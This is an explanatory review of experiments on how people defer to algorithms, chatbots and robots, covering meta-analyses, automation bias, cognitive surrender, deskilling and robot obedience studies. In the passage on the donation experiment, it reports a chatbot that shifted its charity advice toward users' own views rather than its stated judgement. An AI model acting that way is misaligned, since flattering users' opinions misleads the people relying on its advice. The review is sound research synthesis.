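This is weak evidence about experts in general, because it comes from only three events, and following the advice on one of them would have hurt accuracy. The advice gave sanctions a 12% chance, but a government imposed them on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so experience may not be the only reason they resisted advice.

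### Two decades of experiments combined

Researchers have since run hundreds of comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans, and three teams published large syntheses in 2025. The teams report the difference as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations and is positive when people favoured AI.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider two things about a decision: whether AI is more capable than humans at it, and whether it calls for treating someone as an individual. People favoured AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50), which means that if one person rated a human and another rated an AI, the human would get the higher score about 64% of the time.

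The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* gives separate figures for each combination. Those below leave out eight outliers.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The accuracy account predicts the results in the left-hand column. The top right-hand cell counts against it, because people preferred humans even though AI seemed more capable. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a program that identifies skin cancer more accurately. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes such preferences partly to a psychological need "to be recognized as a unique individual".

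A patient may accept that a program is better on average and still doubt that it is better for her, because she thinks it ignores what is unusual about her case. Her preference for a doctor would then still fit the accuracy account, although her judgement might be mistaken. Researchers could test this by showing patients that the program is just as accurate for people with unusual histories. If patients still prefer the doctor, they want something other than a correct diagnosis.

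The classification applies to types of decision, so it can't show that the individuals who thought AI more capable were the ones who preferred it. Results varied so widely within each cell that a new study could easily find aversion even in the favourable one. The synthesis includes no articles from after 2022, so it contains almost nothing about the chatbots people use today.

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion was stronger in transportation and public safety than in business, and weaker in more realistic studies. It shrank over time to nearly zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance.

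The decline fits the accuracy account, since AI became much more capable over those years. So does Zehnle and colleagues' finding that people's views of AI improved most clearly on performance and competence. But people were also growing more familiar with AI, and a trend across different experiments can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of better performance.

The syntheses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. A single average for "AI" is therefore a poor guide to how a particular person will treat a particular system.

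Reducing people's aversion to algorithms is not always an improvement. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23, and 0.55 for changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm. The approaches they consider promising include describing a task as more objective and telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. These could help someone who underrates a good algorithm, but they could also raise trust in a bad one.

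### Ratings of advisers and use of their advice

Many of these comparisons measure what people say about AI, such as whether they trust it or are willing to use it. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. A synthesis that mixes the two can therefore mislead readers about how much people will follow a machine.

In two experiments with language models, people's ratings of advisers did not match how much the advisers influenced them. Participants in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment rated ChatGPT-5.5 far above human advisers but gave about the same amount to charity after talking to either. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet language models persuaded them just as much about everyday moral dilemmas.

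Neither experiment is a good test of the accuracy account, because how much to give to charity has no correct answer, and moral dilemmas often have no answer that everyone accepts. There is no record of how often advice on generosity was right, as there is for a program that diagnoses cancer.

The chatbot's behaviour in the donation experiment is relevant to how much weight such advice deserves. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged only about £37. They conclude that it was accommodating the user's own view.

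On a factual question, an adviser that drifts toward the user's opinion tends to share her errors. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates cuts her typical error by 29%. If they are equally accurate but their errors correlate at 0.9, averaging cuts it by less than 3%. Agreement from such an adviser should barely raise her confidence, though it may feel to her like an independent opinion.

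There is still little evidence on factual tasks with current models. The 2026 city manager experiment found no reliable difference in how much weight people gave to AI and human advice, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

### Where beliefs about accuracy fall short

The accuracy account explains the direction of many of these results. People tend to favor algorithms on numerical tasks, rely on them less after seeing them make mistakes, and trust themselves more when a task is easy. The account has more trouble explaining how little people change their answers in response to advice.

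Logg and colleagues measured this in a final experiment with 671 people, who did another visual estimation task. Some received advice from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314. Others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. If everyone in the pool is about as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, an average of n people has 1/n of the variance, and the formula reduces to

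best weight = n / (n + 1)

This gives an ideal weight of 0.5 for one person and 0.997 for 314. Participants gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation but fell much further short of the ideal with the algorithm than with the person.

Psychologists call underweighting other people's views egocentric discounting. The accuracy account could explain it if people overrate their own accuracy, and participants in the airline task did have more confidence in their own estimates than in another participant's. But the overconfidence would have to be extreme. If errors are independent, giving a random stranger's estimate a weight of 0.24 makes sense only for someone who thinks the stranger's errors are about 1.8 times as large as her own. Giving the average of 314 people's estimates a weight of 0.34 makes sense only if she thinks that average is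 less accurate than her own estimate.

People seem to trust an algorithm's estimates more than their own. In the airline task, participants who could choose between the algorithm and themselves rated their confidence in it at 3.72 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for their own estimate. If accuracy were all that mattered to them, people with that belief should move more than halfway toward the algorithm's advice. But the average weight they gave it, where 0.5 is halfway, was only 0.45 in the first photograph experiment and lower in the song and attraction experiments. When Logg and colleagues used the photograph again and let some people choose their adviser, even those who chose the algorithm gave its advice an average weight of just 0.52. The confidence ratings and the weights came from different people doing different tasks, and the averages could combine people who ignored the advice with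 people who adopted it. Still, the gap suggests that people keep some of their own answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stuck with an intuition even though they acknowledged that another answer was more likely to be right.

Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. The accuracy account predicts an even split. Participants rated their confidence after choosing, when they had a reason to make their ratings match their choice, so the preference for the human may have been even stronger than it looks.

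The harsher reaction to machine errors is harder to classify. It could be a belief about accuracy, since a person who makes a careless mistake may do better next time, while a fixed formula will repeat its mistake whenever the same facts come up. But many participants who saw both records disregarded this direct evidence of who was more accurate overall. The reaction also isn't universal, as Logg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people still preferred the advice of a computerised expert system after seeing it err.

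Control seems to matter too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight adjustment can't improve accuracy much, so people presumably value having a say in the answer.

Over-reliance is easier for the account to explain, because someone can accept a wrong answer without having reasoned badly. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of moles and a program is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 34% of the moles, and the program will be right in 79% of those disagreements. If the doctor can't tell one disagreement from another, her best policy is to side with the program every time. She will then be right 90% of the time, but she will also accept all its mistakes. To do better, she needs something beyond the program's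 overall record to indicate when it is wrong about a particular mole.

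## The effort account, in which people stop checking once an answer is at hand

A doctor who sides with an accurate program in every disagreement could catch some of its mistakes by examining the mole again, but this would take time and attention. According to the effort account, people often defer to avoid this work, and may never have compared the machine's accuracy with their own.

### Automation bias in cockpits and control rooms

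Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used simulated flights to study automation bias in pilots of highly automated aircraft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking other available information, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other instruments contradict it.

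Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that signaled when to respond to the map or gauges. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the map and gauges never were.

The aid failed to report six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. (They still did better overall than students without the aid, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84.)

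The accuracy account doesn't easily explain this result. The students knew that the gauges were always right, and they underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They probably followed its wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions. This resembles Milgram's agentic state, except that the students were handing over a chore rather than moral responsibility.

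Skitka then tested whether people fail to look at other instruments or look at them and dismiss what they see. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time reading how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. People seem to use information about accuracy sensibly when they have both readings, but often don't seek the second one.

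The students in this test had no joystick to distract them and could not lose a plane, so the test is only indirect evidence about the flying task. Two similar tests, about a car and a nuclear plant, also showed a preference for whichever source recommended action. The aid in the flying task usually recommended action when the gauges indicated that none was needed, so this preference may explain some of the commission errors.

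In another version of the flying task, with 144 students, neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen reliably reduced commission errors. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the average from 3.84 errors to 2.59. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed research on automation in 2010, linked such errors to complacency, in which people scrutinise an aid less as they come to trust it. On that view, trust is one reason people don't make the effort to check.

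### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people use help from a chatbot. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a calculator, where people hand over one step but stay in charge of the reasoning.

Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen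 at random, with a short explanation.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. Confidence was not reliably lower among those whose chatbot was wrong more often.

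### What the 79.8% means

The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which participants chose to consult the chatbot, which may have been mostly ones they found hard or didn't want to think about. It doesn't show how they would have treated the chatbot's answers to the other puzzles. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people are tempted to give on their own, and Shaw and Nave did not collect participants' answers before they consulted the chatbot. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having followed it.

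The accuracy figures are better evidence, because chance determined who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. Access to a wrong chatbot reduced accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, including those on which nobody opened the chat. Participants consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong. If it affected only those puzzles, then

fall in accuracy when people consulted it = 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

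On this estimate, about a quarter of the time that people consulted a wrong chatbot, it led them to answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right. This is a large effect, but much smaller than 79.8%. In most of the other cases in which they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

Participants also had good reason to trust the chatbot. It was wrong about half the time only because the researchers had made it so, which they did not tell participants in Study 1. Even this chatbot helped on average. People scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a mean of 51.3%, compared with 45.8% when they worked alone. A right answer added 25.2 points and a wrong one took away 14.3, so access would raise accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 14.3/(25.2 + 14.3), or 36%, of the time, assuming people consulted and followed it just as often. Shaw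 and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Across the three studies, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and each of these cases was classified as surrender. But a final answer doesn't show how carefully the person checked it. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing would be classified the same way as someone who copied the answer without reading.

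### Time pressure, pay and feedback

If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when they are short of time and less when they have a reason to take care. Shaw and Nave tested these predictions in their other two studies.

In Study 2, 485 people did the puzzles, about half of them with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people under time pressure consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (49.9% versus 53.9% of the time) and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% versus 74.6%). This is not what we would expect from the effort account, although asking the chatbot also uses up some of the 30 seconds.

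Shaw and Nave's analysis of all three studies found that under time pressure, more people followed the chatbot's wrong answer relative to the number who rejected it and found the right one. The share who rejected it and found the right one fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, while the share who followed the wrong answer rose by only about four points. Time pressure seems mainly to have kept people from solving the puzzle after they had rejected the chatbot's answer.

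Pay and feedback had a much clearer effect. In Study 3, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
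| Difference between the two | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
| Correct answers with the chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the correct ones. They therefore became much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, whereas the extra explanations in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment barely changed this ability.

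The last two rows are less encouraging, because they show no sign that pay and feedback reduced how far people fell below their unaided accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles even without the chatbot. With a wrong chatbot, these people scored 18.7 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 11.7 points for people without pay or feedback. The larger drop could be due to chance, because the unaided figure comes from a single puzzle per person.

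### Separating effort from belief in accuracy

Study 3 can't show whether people had been saving effort or trusting the chatbot too much, because feedback also revealed how often it was wrong. A simple calculation shows how closely the two explanations are connected. Let r be the probability that a machine's answer is right, as the user sees it. Let d be the chance that a check would catch and correct an error, L the loss from a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking in time and effort. Then checking is worthwhile when

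(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose a participant stands to lose 20 cents for a wrong answer, ignoring the lottery, and is sure that checking would catch any error. If she thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time, checking gains her an average of one cent, so she may reasonably not bother. If feedback convinces her that it is right only half the time, checking gains her an average of 10 cents. Her new belief about accuracy affects her answer by changing how much effort she makes.

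Researchers could separate effort from beliefs about the machine's accuracy by holding one constant and varying the other. Paying people for correct answers, without feedback, gives them no new information about the machine, so pay would make no difference if only beliefs about accuracy mattered. Researchers could also make checking easier, such as by putting the relevant figures on the same screen as the advice. If people then reject more wrong answers and still follow the right ones, they are probably checking, whereas if they reject more of both, they have probably just become more suspicious.

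*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of pay without feedback. Its five experiments involved 3,132 people and six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and some earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

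In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically for everyone in the AI groups, so the results don't depend on who chose to ask for it.

| | No pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no AI | 27% | 27% |
| Correct answers, AI answer shown | 7% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 35% | 39% |
| Declined to answer, AI answer shown | 1% | 7% |

Pay did not improve the accuracy of people working alone, but it doubled the accuracy of people who saw the AI's answer. The paid group had learned nothing new about the AI, so some people who saw its answer had evidently been accepting wrong answers that they could have rejected if they had taken more care. This is the best evidence here for the effort account. But pay recovered only seven of the 20 points that people lost by seeing the AI's answer, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

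Trust could account for much of the rest. With equal rewards and penalties, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong, so anyone who thinks the AI is usually right should rarely say "I don't know". The experiment also couldn't measure how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice, because almost none of the advice was correct. The penalty may have made people warier of all the AI's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, and they leave open whether trust, effort or the fluency of the answer was responsible.

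Shaw and Nave's questionnaires suggest that trust also matters, since people in Study 1 who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, however, so the ratings could partly reflect what they had just done. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. Shaw and Nave think that surrender involves more than "mere effort saving", because people treat a fluent and confident answer as authoritative.

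### Loss of unaided skill

People who let a machine do the work may also become worse at doing it themselves, which would make checking harder and give them another reason not to check.

The most prominent evidence of lost skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and some afterwards. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods in one country and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall. Sánchez (2026) assesses the study in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and found no other direct evidence in a search that ended in August 2026.

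A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
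| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change in either group's detection rate between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, a fall as large as the one in the 2025 study would be just outside the margin of error, although the two studies counted different growths. But AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection rate, and they may have kept searching as carefully as before, which would have given them little opportunity to lose their skill. Among the less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so their results are less certain.

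AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

In mathematics, by contrast, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. The researchers attribute this to cognitive surrender and note that calculators and search engines did not lead to a similar decline. A detection system that points out a possible polyp leaves the doctor to examine it, whereas a chatbot can solve a student's entire problem. It is therefore plausible that some uses of AI erode skill and others don't.

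### Incentives and the machine's status

The effort account predicts that incentives and feedback will affect deference more than the machine's status does. If a bank pays its clerks for correct loan decisions and tells them how past decisions turned out, they should catch more of the loan program's errors. Giving the program a grander title should make little difference, whereas under the obedience account it should increase deference.

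Researchers could test this by varying the title and the pay independently while showing every clerk the same accuracy record. Shaw and Nave did not make this comparison. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also did not test whether making an AI seem more human causes surrender.

Good feedback is harder to provide in a bank than in a puzzle experiment. The bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have done so. A clerk who wrongly refuses someone on the program's advice may therefore never discover her mistake. Paying her for each file she completes can also discourage checking, because every minute she spends on a doubtful recommendation costs her money.

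## Whether people obey machines, conform to them or are persuaded by them

A clerk who approves a loan on a program's recommendation might be treating the program as her superior, in which case she is responding to its rank, as the obedience account says. She might instead think the recommendation is wrong but go along with it because disagreeing feels uncomfortable or improper. This is called normative pressure, and it is one of the pressures in the situational account. Or she might find the program's explanation convincing. This is persuasion, and it fits the accuracy account best because she now believes the program's answer.

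### Robots in the experimenter's role

Researchers at the University of Manitoba had a robot play the role of Milgram's experimenter, but made the task boring instead of cruel. Two of them describe the experiment in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants changed the endings of file names from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to supply data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to stop heard a series of prods, beginning with "Please continue. We need more data." The prods came from a 27-year-old man in a lab coat for half the participants, and from a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a child-like voice, for the other half.

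86% of participants worked until the end when the man was in charge, compared with 46% when the robot was. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but had carried on anyway.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to robots with other kinds of bodies. About half of participants kept following a robot's directions after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or how autonomous it seemed, and suggest its perceived authority may matter more.

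A Polish team then used shocks. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) compared a robot with a professor, each giving orders to 20 people. They used the shortened procedure, which stops at the tenth switch. A later experiment by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, returned to dull work.

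| Experiment | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Manitoba | 86% | 46% |
| Giving shocks, Poland | 90% | 90% |
| Tedious work, Poland | 75% | 63% |

The equal obedience rates in the shock experiment are weaker evidence than they seem. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that two people refused in each group, at the seventh and ninth switches with the professor and at the eighth with the robot. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The procedure also tends to produce about 90% obedience, as it did among Grzyb and Dolinski's examiners, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

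Obedience also doesn't guarantee good work. In Maj and colleagues' experiment, people worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, which a supervisor would miss by counting only how many people stayed.

The robot in Manitoba was also a poor conversationalist. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled it, its replies were less varied than the man's, and it needed "thinking time" before answering. People may have disobeyed it because it was easier to out-argue. To avoid this problem, *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gave human and robot coaches the same script and had them ignore any question it didn't cover. Participants searched radar images for hostile vehicles, and the coach urged them to keep practising when they asked to stop. They complied with robots for up to 11 minutes but with a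 human for longer, so the human advantage doesn't depend on better conversation.

### The researchers behind the robot

Participants in these experiments might have been obeying the researchers who put the robot there. In Manitoba, the researchers said they were helping the engineering department test the robot's artificial intelligence, so putting up with the robot also helped the engineers. The Manitoba team itself suggests, in a passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, that participants may have seen a human, and not the robot, as the one really in charge.

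Some of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts on recorded instructions, but this is not considered obedience to a machine, because the tape recorder was relaying a human's instructions. The robot may have been doing the same in a more elaborate way.

Researchers could test this by having the human experimenter say before she leaves that she already has all the data she needs, but that the robot may ask for more. People who were obeying her would then stop when they got bored. If about half of them still worked for the full 80 minutes, the robot would seem to have some authority of its own, or at least to be hard to refuse.

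The file-renaming results count against the accuracy and effort accounts as complete explanations of deference, because participants had no question of fact to answer and renaming files for 80 minutes doesn't save effort. But the results can't separate obedience from identification, because "We need more data" is both an instruction and an appeal to a shared project.

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto varied a robot's rank more directly, presenting it as either an authority or a peer, and measured how far its advice changed people's answers. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that people were more willing to take advice from the peer, although the researchers had expected the authority to be more persuasive. In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Saunderson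 suggests that people lack a "sense of shared identity" with robots and so may not see them as legitimate authorities. Participants may also have felt threatened.

This counts against the prediction that higher rank produces more deference. A defender of the obedience account could reply that authority has to come from an institution, so a loan program that a bank has made its official standard has it, but a robot acting like a boss in a laboratory doesn't. None of these experiments tested a machine with institutional authority.

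### Wrong labels on easy pictures

The psychologist Solomon Asch designed the classic test of conformity in the 1950s. Participants made a very easy visual judgement after several other people, all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group in 37% of trials.

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, adapted this idea to AI. In four studies, 1,445 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, classified simple images with an AI's recommendations. People could do the tasks perfectly without help, yet a substantial share of workers followed plainly wrong recommendations. Their earlier report, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), covers three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed the wrong advice on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. They followed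 it more often when it came from an algorithm than when identical advice came from humans.

The workers could see the right answer, so ordinary uncertainty can't explain why they conformed. Liel and Zalmanson propose that algorithms have a legitimacy in the workplace that makes contradicting them feel improper. They asked workers how uncomfortable they felt disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the conformity.

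Discomfort can have several causes, however. A worker may feel uneasy because contradicting the AI seems rude, because she suspects its answer reflects something she missed, or because she worries that whoever posted the task will check her answers against the AI's and refuse to pay. Only the first reason is clearly normative pressure. The researchers also measured discomfort instead of manipulating it, so its link with conformity doesn't show which caused the other.

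Workers might also have copied the label to save effort, without properly looking at the picture. That would explain the result, and also why conformity fell when workers thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. But a higher-impact decision also gives someone a better reason to put up with an awkward disagreement, so the fall doesn't favour either explanation. Effort alone can't explain why workers followed the algorithm more than they followed people, because copying a person's label saves just as much work.

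### Answers given aloud and in private

People who conform only to avoid disapproval can be expected to return to their own opinion when nobody can see their answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) collected both public and private answers in an experiment with 165 people in Russia, including a control group that received no advice. Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of the dilemmas, the advisers gave answers that the researchers expected most participants to reject.

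One group joined a video call with six actors, who posed as participants and all gave the same answer. A second group heard an AI's answer in a synthetic voice, and a third heard the AI's answer followed by a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The AI's speech was in fact recordings that an assistant played. Participants gave their own answer aloud and then entered it on a private form.

| Source of influence | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
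|---|---|
| Six people | 56.2% |
| AI with reasons | 2.6% |
| AI with a bare answer | 0.8% |

People evidently told the group things they didn't believe, but they hardly ever did this with a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and added that a crowd might judge him. Among those who heard only the AI's answers, the tiny gap between public and private responses may only mean that the AI had little influence, leaving people nothing to take back in private. The results from those who heard reasons are better evidence, because their answers did shift and they stood by the new answers on the private form.

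This result weakens the case for normative pressure as a general explanation of deference to machines. It doesn't refute Liel and Zalmanson, because their workers were doing paid tasks and may have had an employer in mind. Pressure that seems to come from a machine at work may come from the people who will see that someone has overruled it.

### Agreement among several AIs

A unanimous panel can both put pressure on people to agree and give them good evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba studied this with 348 people, who predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their date again. Participants made a prediction, read advice with explanations from one, three or five AIs, and predicted again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

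Small panels of AIs improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. Participants relied too much on a panel when its members largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused participants.

Some of this is what the accuracy account predicts. Suppose the AIs' errors are independent. Three AIs that are each right 70% of the time will all be right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all be wrong with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

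0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

When a panel of three AIs splits two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single AI. A person who relies less on a split panel is responding sensibly to the evidence.

Panels of five allow a better test. Under the same assumption, five AIs that agree are right about 99% of the time, and a majority of four against one is right about 93% of the time, so one dissenter should make little difference to someone who cares only about accuracy. If reliance on the panel falls sharply when one AI dissents, the dissenter has probably also relieved some pressure, as the rebellious teachers may have done in Milgram's experiment.

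Real AIs often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers all learned from the same 500 training cases for each task. If they had made identical errors, a unanimous panel would have been right only 70% of the time, however many members it had. Someone who treats each AI's answer as independent evidence will therefore trust their agreement too much, even if she feels no pressure to conform.

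Machines that seem incompetent have less influence, at least on adults, apparently even when several machines agree. Smithsonian Magazine describes a conformity experiment in which a group of small robots swayed children but not adults. Participants said they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to know the answer.

### Advice with and without reasons

Venerina and colleagues also compared how far each source moved people's answers, using a score on which a lower number means more conformity. The average was 1.56 for AI answers without reasons, 1.23 for AI answers with reasons and 1.12 for the group of six people. The AI had clearly more influence when it gave reasons, and its influence then did not differ reliably from that of the group.

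That last comparison doesn't show that AI reasoning and a human majority are equally powerful. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is around 0.3, almost as large as the gap between the two kinds of AI. The score is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it as the distance from reference answers derived from the control group. Nobody had tried to influence that group, so being close to its answers would normally show independence. The researchers may have reversed the control group's answers to make the reference, but their description doesn't make this clear.

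A larger experiment found that giving reasons for the advice made no difference. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

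| Source and form of advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

These effects are very large, but the true ones are probably smaller, because Krügel and colleagues excluded people who could not say afterwards who had advised them or what the advice was. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it. Still, nothing in the table suggests that arguments made the advice more influential. ChatGPT and the moral adviser had about the same influence, although participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the adviser rated his. This counts against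 rank as an explanation. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice as a way out of an unpleasant dilemma. This resembles the effort account, except that people are avoiding distress more than work.

The two experiments may conflict because they used different kinds of advice. People disagree about the trolley problem, so either recommendation can seem reasonable without an argument. Venerina and colleagues' AI gave answers that its listeners were likely to find wrong, and some people who heard them without reasons concluded that the AI was undertrained. An explanation may matter most when the advice is so surprising that people suspect a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving both ordinary and surprising advice, with and without reasons, in the same experiment.

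Asking people why they followed a machine's advice won't settle whether they obeyed it, conformed to it or were persuaded by it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who agreed with a robot adviser gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. None mentioned following it blindly. But few people would admit to that, and someone who has already accepted an answer can usually find an argument for it.

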